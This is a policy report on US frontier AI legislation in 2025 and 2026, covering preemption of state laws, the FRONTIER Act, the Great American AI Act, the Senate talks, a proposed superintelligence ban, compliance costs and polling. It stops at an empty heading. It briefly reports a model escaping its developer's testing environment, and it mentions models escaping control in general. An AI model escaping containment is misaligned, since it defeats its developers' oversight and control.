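AEI's October 2026 comparison of frontier laws covered only three states, all of which had Democratic governors and legislatures when they acted. Some Republicans have proposed bills too. In Michigan, a Republican representative introduced a bill in 2025 that would require safety plans and audits. In Utah, a Republican proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House opposed the Utah bill, and it died that March. This is clearer evidence than Colorado's case that federal pressure works, although many bills die without such pressure.

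California legislators are now considering measures that go well beyond disclosure. On December 7, 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports. A package announced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

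SB 53 mostly required companies to document their practices. A cap on research would force them to change those practices, so the proposals lack one of the main advantages that helped the disclosure laws pass. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of the proposals that the legislature passes.

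## Federal bills to suspend or replace state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress came close to suspending nearly all state AI laws in 2025, a few months before California enacted SB 53. The main House bills since then would displace less state law and offer more federal regulation in return. The two newest proposals would let states keep stricter rules. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

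### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws with criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could not have required chatbot companies to warn their users, for example, though it could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud.

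Companies would have taken on no federal duties in exchange. The provision included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examined which state laws were at risk in five areas, including children's online safety and government use of AI. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium.

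Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, which made this one attractive to supporters of the moratorium who couldn't find 60 votes. But Senate rules limit such bills mostly to spending and taxes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal money. A state that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds would have had to pause its AI laws. An equal split among 56 states and territories would have given each about $9 million, which many states could have afforded to refuse. Maria Cantwell argued that the wording also endangered the states' existing BEAD money.

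Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then changed sides twice. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on voice imitation and children's online safety, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said a company could call almost any child safety rule a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that Congress should not block the states before it had passed its own protections. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the moratorium.

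The Senate struck the moratorium early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The total overstates the opposition, because some of the 99 had supported a moratorium until Blackburn's reversal left it without enough votes.

But some Republicans opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists state lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates among the opponents. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, whose vote the budget bill had needed to pass the House, said she had voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium.

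### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again that November with the defense bill. Congress passes one every year, so a provision that could not pass alone may get through as part of it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republicans were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They had still not published the text five days later, when Bullock wrote that the late attempt might mean another version of the moratorium.

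President Trump publicly supported the effort, but the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had little reason to accept preemption without federal safeguards. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in early December that leaders would look for another bill to include the provision in. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11.

Congress had another chance in 2026 to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), a November 29 review of the preemption fight, mentions no preemption provision in the defense bill. But the 2025 attempt began only in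 late November, so the absence of a provision in the fall is weak evidence about the final bill.

### Preemption with some regulation attached

In March 2026 Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a way to write Trump's executive order into law while protecting children, creators and others. Blackburn contrasted it with "AI amnesty", meaning preemption that places no requirements on companies. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she was running for governor of Tennessee and had worked on the draft with the White House.

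*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an earlier outline of the bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes a duty of care that would require AI developers to design and run their systems to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. This goes well beyond the disclosure that the state frontier laws require.

Two days after Blackburn's draft, the White House released recommendations to Congress rather than a bill. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which fits poorly with a broad duty of care. The first detailed text with sponsors from both parties came from the House.

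### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. On June 4 they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

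The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, testing and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced general laws, as well as rules on how companies offer or use AI.

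The federal duties in the draft mostly copied the states' template. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and every frontier developer with more than $50 million to report serious incidents within 15 days. The main addition was a stronger audit. Twice a year, large developers would have had to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The auditor would have judged whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do.

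Bullock gives a good reason to prefer the federal version. Under the Illinois statute, developers will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete for clients by being lenient, and no agency has explicit power to write stricter rules for them. The federal version would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for audits and revoke the licenses of auditors who didn't meet them. The department could also have set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. California can't do that, and Bullock describes xAI's framework there as "barebones".

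If the draft had become law on July 1, 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement when it began in 2028, because auditing how a developer manages risk before release counts as regulating development. The first federal audit would have been due by July 1, 2028. The bar on state laws would have expired on July 1, 2030, but so would the federal disclosure and audit duties, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Illinois could then probably have enforced its law again, unless Congress had renewed these provisions, as it repeatedly did with the bar on internet access taxes.

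The effect on chatbot rules was harder to predict. A rule requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine would probably have survived, because it concerns how a company offers its product. The outcome was less clear for a rule against encouraging self-harm if a company could comply only by retraining its model. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the line between deployment and development is hard to draw in such cases.

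Bullock thinks courts would have looked at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it refused to let California regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. A law written for companies that run chatbots could therefore be preempted if those companies could comply only by changing how they train the model. Bullock cites Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act as a law that might be preempted. He also expected the clause to preempt parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

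The sponsors described a narrower effect. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It listed as preempted California's requirement that developers summarize their training data and part of the state's requirement to label AI-generated content. Roll Call observed that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

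Few groups liked every part of the exchange. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, complained that it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Its response only partly fits the theory of defensive preemption, because the group wanted a national standard but resisted one of the main duties that made the bill acceptable to Trahan.

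Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded it would do more harm than good. His main concern was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when more capable models might make stricter rules politically possible. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass such laws, so a federal law that was adequate in 2026 might stay in place long after it became too weak.

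### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It kept the draft's frontier safety rules but dropped the three-year limit on preemption and narrowed the scope of that preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies and people that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

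Under this clause, Illinois would permanently lose its audit requirement. States could still require chatbots to identify themselves and developers to train them not to encourage self-harm among minors. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing state laws, but the summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets.

The bill sorts developers by how much they spend as well as how much they earn. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these thresholds over the previous three years:

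| Developer | Revenue above | AI development spending of at least | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | None | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | $50 million | $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | $5 billion | $10 billion | Also let a licensed verifier judge whether safeguards are adequate |

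A company that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million in those three years would avoid most of the duties in the state laws, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue, but it would count as a large developer under the federal bill. However, the June draft would have given every large developer a licensed verifier, while the July bill gives one only to very large developers.

The federal bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do, counting "loss of control" of a model even if nobody dies or gets hurt. The Hugging Face hack, which fell below California's reporting threshold, would probably have qualified. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte,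 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk; no state frontier law has a similar power. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding of risk. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

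Developers would also get some protection, because federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. This had become a practical concern on June 12, when the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which effectively forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise because Congress had given them no suitable law.

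Some earlier critics supported the new bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The narrower preemption had resolved the group's main objection. Bullock was also much more positive than before. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes him calling it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. A sponsor chose to publish these endorsements, but several endorsers also asked for changes.

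The most concrete problem was that preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California's framework requirement is already in force, so there could be a year in which neither the state nor the federal government required one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI made the same objection in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and expected the market for licensed verifiers to take years to develop.

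ARI also objected to the bill's test, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company would make this judgment itself before releasing a model, although it has a financial interest in the answer. The government could step in later if the danger was imminent. The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protection.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after that.

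### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that might have gone further. They published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms that people close to the talks described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

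If the final text kept these terms, the public would get more than the states' disclosure laws now provide. The effect on state laws would depend on wording that the negotiators had not published. A clause preempting state laws on catastrophic risk would displace Illinois's audit requirement but leave most chatbot rules in place, while one preempting state laws on AI in general could displace both.

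The senators disagreed about who should test the models and how much power the government should have. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. No bill appears to have followed by late November.

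### From a ceiling to a floor

Democrats won control of the House in the November 2026 elections. From January 2027 they will choose the Speaker and lead the committees, including Energy and Commerce, where the FRONTIER Act is pending. Republicans passed the 2025 moratorium through the House without any Democratic votes, which they won't be able to do in the new Congress. Democrats can't enact a law alone either, because President Trump can veto it and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

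Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised bill replaces the bar on state obligations with what she calls "floor preemption", so state laws more protective than the federal law would survive. She said in her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would come later.

If the federal law required annual audits and New York required quarterly ones, the July bill would have blocked New York's rule, while the revised bill would let it stand. Other cases will depend on the text. If a state required more frequent audits than Congress did but let auditors see fewer documents, someone would have to decide whether the state's rule was more protective.

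| Proposal | Illinois's yearly audit | A rule that chatbots identify themselves as machines | A rule on training chatbots not to encourage self-harm among minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Falls for ten years | Falls for ten years | Falls for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Falls for three years | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Falls permanently | Survives | Survives |
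| FRONTIER Act as revised, November 2026 | Survives if more protective than the federal audit | Survives | Survives |

The election probably encouraged Trahan to drop the ceiling, since a Democratic House has less need to trade away state power. But Democrats and safety groups had been pressing her to do that since June, so she might have dropped it anyway.

The revision makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but less attractive to companies, because it would leave in place many of the differing state laws that companies complain about. It is unclear whether Obernolte, who originally wanted preemption, will support the revised bill.

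On the same day, a second bipartisan group in the House proposed federal standards that states could exceed. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The White House had opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah earlier that year, so her support suggests that some Republicans still disagree with the White House about state authority. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text.

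Sponsors will have to introduce any unfinished bills again when the new Congress begins in January.

### A national ban

All of these bills would let companies keep building more capable models, subject to conditions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to stop them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, which usually means AI far more capable than people. Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the listed traits could cover AI that already exists.

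If California banned the development of superintelligence, a company could move the work to Texas. A federal ban would apply in both states, though not in other countries.

No state had enacted such a ban for Congress to copy, so the bill is not a case of a state rule spreading upward. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. California legislators have proposed limits on the same kind of research, so the idea is developing in California and in Congress at about the same time.

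The broader bill has little chance of becoming law soon, because it would need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has tried to reduce AI regulation. Sanders has kept pressing for it. In early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

### Lobbying and campaign money

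Technology companies have lobbied against individual state laws while asking Congress to override them. CCIA, the technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The group also argues that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is therefore not evidence that state laws slow adoption as much as CCIA assumes.

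Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, the fund that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier law, reported raising $125 million in 2025 and wants one national standard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes preemption without a strong federal law and supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Carson, ARI's president, helps lead Public First Action. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts in the week of the June draft, urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation".

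These sums cover many races and issues, so they don't show how much either side spent on preemption alone. They also can't explain the 99–1 vote, because Leading the Future began in August 2025, the month after the Senate struck the moratorium. ARI ran its advertisements five months before Trahan adopted the position the group demanded, but by then she had also heard from other Democrats, state officials and the groups that helped her rewrite the bill.

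## Which earlier cases are a fair guide to frontier AI

Congress could override the state frontier AI laws quickly, as it did with California's spam law, or argue about them for years, as it has about privacy. An earlier case is a good guide only if it resembles frontier AI in the ways that affected the result. The table compares five earlier disputes with the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

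| | Facial recognition bans | Privacy laws | Spam, 2003 | Food labels, 2016 | Car emissions, 1967 | Frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule bind? | Mostly a city's own staff | Companies nationwide | Advertisers nationwide | Products sold nationwide | Products sold nationwide | Products sold nationwide |
| How many firms does it cover? | Few or none | Many thousands | Any that advertise by email | Many | Few | Perhaps a dozen |
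| Can one firm meet every version at once? | Not an issue | Mostly | Yes, but some would lose their business | Yes | Not always | Yes, so far |
| Does industry want a federal rule? | Only some vendors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on any terms |
| Is a federal substitute on offer? | Only a pause tied to federal use and grants | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in 2025; yes since 2026 |
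| Does a large state defend its law? | No | Yes | Not effectively | No | Yes | Probably |
| What did Congress do? | Nothing | Nothing | Set a ceiling | Set a ceiling | Set a ceiling, but exempted California | Undecided |

A city's facial recognition ban applies mainly to its own employees, so the vendor can keep selling to everyone else. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, can't train a separate model for each state, as The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* points out, so a state rule about training affects customers everywhere.

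The state laws were easier to pass because there are few frontier developers, so legislators upset few local businesses. Being few could also help the developers in Congress, since a dozen rich companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than thousands of small ones.

A developer can comply with all three frontier laws at once. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows differences between the California and New York laws on points such as deadlines and penalties, but the laws don't conflict. Different car emission standards could conflict, because an engine change that cuts one pollutant can increase another. An email marketer could have asked people in every state for consent, but a company that depended on unsolicited messages might not have survived.

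AI companies want a national standard, but they don't accept every duty that might come with one. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry as well as civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The closest precedent for the 2025 moratorium was the bar on internet access taxes, because the moratorium offered no safety rules to replace the state laws. Now that the main bills include federal duties, cars and food labels are better comparisons.

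In Washington, California officials defended the state's privacy law and car standards. California's spam law had not taken effect when Congress replaced it, and no senator voted against the federal bill. Vermont was too small to protect its food labels alone. California would probably defend its frontier law, but its members of Congress are divided. Eight of them intervened against the state's stronger AI bill in 2024, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

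Among the four earlier rules that bound national companies, whether a large state defended the rule best separates the cases where a federal ceiling on state rules came quickly from the others. In all four, industry wanted a federal rule and Congress had a substitute to consider, so neither factor explains the difference. With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence.

### The nearest analogies

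The facial recognition bans may be a good guide to bans on AI use by public agencies, though they are a poor guide to the disclosure laws. City councils passed them most easily where the police didn't yet depend on the software. A state that wanted to ban its agencies from using frontier models would probably face more resistance each year, as more employees came to rely on the models.

Privacy is the closest match overall. State laws bound national companies, industry asked for a single standard, California resisted, and every general federal bill failed. But disputes over private lawsuits helped defeat those bills, and none of the three frontier AI laws lets the general public sue, so a federal deal on AI faces one fewer obstacle. Congress may also feel more pressure to act on AI. Lori Trahan agreed to work on a federal bill after Anthropic announced a model that could carry out cyberattacks,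 while privacy violations rarely created that kind of urgency.

In the spam and food label cases, companies faced a deadline for changing their products or practices. The frontier laws have start dates too, but these have alarmed companies less because the leading developers already published safety plans. California's law took effect in January 2026 without a federal override. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, could worry companies more. California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI would worry them much more, because it would limit research they want to do. If California enacted the cap with a start date a few months away, the spam case would become a better guide than the privacy case.

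The car emissions law is a possible model for compromise. Under it, Congress sets a national standard but lets California go further and other states copy California's rules. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give states more freedom, since any state could exceed the federal minimum.

### What a local ban on training could achieve

A ban on training frontier models is a different kind of rule from the disclosure laws, and none of the cases in the table closely matches it. The main difficulty is that a company can train a model in one state and sell it in another.

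The largest AI data centers are already outside the states with frontier laws. According to the research group Epoch AI, the five with the most computing power are in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio. An earlier version of its data covered 14 large sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. If California banned training on computers within its borders, developers could continue training at these sites. A broader ban could also stop staff in San Francisco from directing training elsewhere. Moving researchers is harder than moving a computing job, but companies would have a strong financial reason to move them.

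A city has even less power. California law already blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A city that hosts a large data center could try to ban training there, but it would struggle to enforce the ban because the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. The city could much more easily check whether a company had built a new data hall without a permit.

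A state has more influence over sales. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in certain conditions, even if the farms were in other states. A state might similarly allow sales of a frontier model only if the developer trained it with certain safeguards.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from American customers, including $1.2 billion from Californians. If California required safeguards that cost $200 million, the developer would probably adopt them to keep the California market, and customers in every state would get a model trained with them. If California instead banned the sale of all frontier models, the developer could stop selling there and keep the other $8.8 billion.

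| State rule | A developer's likely response | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| No training within the state | Train in another state | Some delay, but little lasting effect |
| No sales of frontier models | Leave that state's market | Small, unless several large states join |
| Sales only of models trained with certain safeguards | Adopt the safeguards if they cost less than leaving | Could change training for the whole country |
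| Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | Comply | No direct limit, but outsiders learn more |

A sales ban would also give Californians limited protection from a catastrophe. Thieves could steal a model trained in Texas, or the model could escape its developer's control, even if California banned its sale.

Rules that force changes in training are also easier to challenge in court than disclosure requirements. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that the pork decision doesn't settle the question, because AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than older products did. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that courts ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union, a separate test that judges would first have to accept. But Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several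 States* notes that the main state AI laws don't discriminate against out-of-state companies, which rules out one common ground for a challenge.

Restrictions on data centers could slow training more if enough places adopted them. Voters approved limits or bans in at least 38 jurisdictions in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs then told investors to expect short-term pauses that could affect about 45% of planned U.S. expansion. The forecast does not cover sites already in use. According to Newsroom America's summary, the technology writer Casey Newton doubts that such bans can control AI because labs can move construction to other states or countries "or even into space".

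A local training ban might therefore matter mainly for its political effect. Cambridge's pause on DNA research lasted about seven months and led to rules that other towns and two states took up in some form. A ban on training could start a similar debate even if no company stopped work. Companies couldn't escape a national ban by moving to another state. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases and require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems.

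### Arguments for a federal ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling often point to competition with China. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that Chinese companies follow one national framework while American startups waste engineers' time on contradictory state rules. The essay concedes that China does not regulate AI lightly. Its argument applies better to the broad state laws on automated decisions than to the frontier laws, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most duties.

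A stronger national security argument is that federal agencies have information and expertise that states lack. They hold classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. California's emergency services office can't easily match either. But Congress could give federal agencies more power to test models without canceling state laws.

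Another argument is that one state should not govern the others. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, complains that officials in New York, New Jersey and Maryland have celebrated adopting California's standards, and that such states impose their preferences on the national economy. Those three states chose to follow California, so the complaint is more convincing for people in states that didn't, who may get a different product because of a law they had no vote on. But the same reasoning applies to lenient states. If Texas allows risky training, Californians may share the danger without having voted on it. Both problems are reasons for Congress to decide, but not reasons for it to prefer a strict rule or a weak one.

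Companies also object to the cost of complying with many laws. No study appears to have measured what developers spend on complying with the frontier laws, so the debate relies on estimates. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* uses a similar method and collects official estimates for other rules.

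| Rule | Estimated work for each company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, early version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Answers from language models |
| Proposed federal reports on advanced models | About 333 hours a year if 15 companies share the work | Commerce Department estimate of 5,000 hours in total |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 hours in the first year | Economists' study for the state |
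| California privacy risk assessments | 120 hours in the first year | The same study, after talks with industry |

California's study valued lawyers' time at $100.61 an hour. At that rate, even 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or less than 0.06% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to meet all the frontier duties. Three separate laws at that price would cost less than 0.2% of that revenue.

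These figures could be far too low. They cover paperwork and routine compliance, not the cost of delaying or redesigning a model, and outside lawyers charge much more. Three business groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was a serious underestimate. The figures for the early RAISE Act could also be too high for the present law, which lacks the early version's audits and ban on unreasonably risky models. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. A federal review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

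The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a much larger estimate, that applying Colorado's 2024 AI act nationwide could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in economic output by 2030 (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). The Chamber got this result by putting another group's projection of a 1% fall in productivity into an economic model. Colorado repealed the act before any company had to comply, so nobody could check the projection. The act also covered ordinary employers and lenders, so the estimate is a poor guide to laws that cover a dozen AI developers.

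Crenshaw and Richards also argue that national companies in effect have to follow the strictest state's law. If so, several state laws burden a frontier developer little more than the strictest one alone would, apart from extra forms and fees, and the main disagreement is about how strict the rule should be.

### Arguments against a ceiling

State officials and safety groups object that Congress wants to remove state protections without adequate federal replacements. The National Conference of State Legislatures declared its "strong opposition" to the 2025 moratorium in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about the June 2026 draft, even though it contained federal duties. Congress has given them reason to doubt that it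 will act. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

A second objection is that states learn faster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories trying different approaches to AI law. Officials might learn from the differences among the frontier laws whether reports filed within 72 hours are more useful than those filed within 15 days, or whether Illinois's audits find problems that California's disclosures miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favored policies that generate evidence. But three laws with mostly the same text provide few experiments, and no one can quickly tell whether any of them prevents a rare catastrophe. The Regulatory Review essay objects that a state has no right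 to run an experiment whose participants live elsewhere.

A ceiling is also hard to lift, which is another reason for caution, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued about the June 2026 draft. The spam law's limits on state rules, for example, are still in place after more than twenty years. State laws can become outdated too, but each state can amend its own without waiting for the others. An expiration date would reduce the danger, although Congress could keep renewing the ceiling, as it did with the bar on internet access taxes.

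The arguments for federal action are stronger than the arguments for a federal ceiling, which would stop states from passing stricter laws. A federal minimum could provide national testing, emergency powers and protection in states with no law. Only the arguments about cost and one state's influence over the rest support a ceiling, and the cost of the present frontier laws looks small. A ceiling would become easier to justify if states passed conflicting rules that a developer could not obey at the same time.

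### What polls show

Polls appear to disagree about who should regulate AI, partly because they ask different questions.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of U.S. adults surveyed said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Among Democrats, 57% chose the federal government, compared with 48% of Republicans. The survey covered 1,330 adults from a probability-based online panel between February 17 and March 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

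Questions about blocking state laws produce a different result. In a November 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, 57% of voters opposed using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. The institute campaigns against preemption, and some respondents may have objected more to using a military bill than to the policy itself. The institute's summary claims majorities across parties, but only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 25% in favor.

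Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that in a May 2025 poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% opposed the proposed moratorium. Annenberg did not offer "both" as an answer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also asked voters whether they agreed with a statement against forcing states "to sit on the sidelines". That wording is less neutral than Annenberg's.

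Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one, while Annenberg found that people prefer federal leadership, also by more than three to one. People may want Washington to lead in principle but distrust the officials now in charge. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* supports this explanation. In February 2026 Pew found that Democrats were less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, although Annenberg found that Democrats were more likely to want federal leadership.

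A federal floor fits these results better than a ceiling, because a floor would let Congress lead without blocking the states. But none of these polls asked people to choose between the two.

### How far the comparison can go

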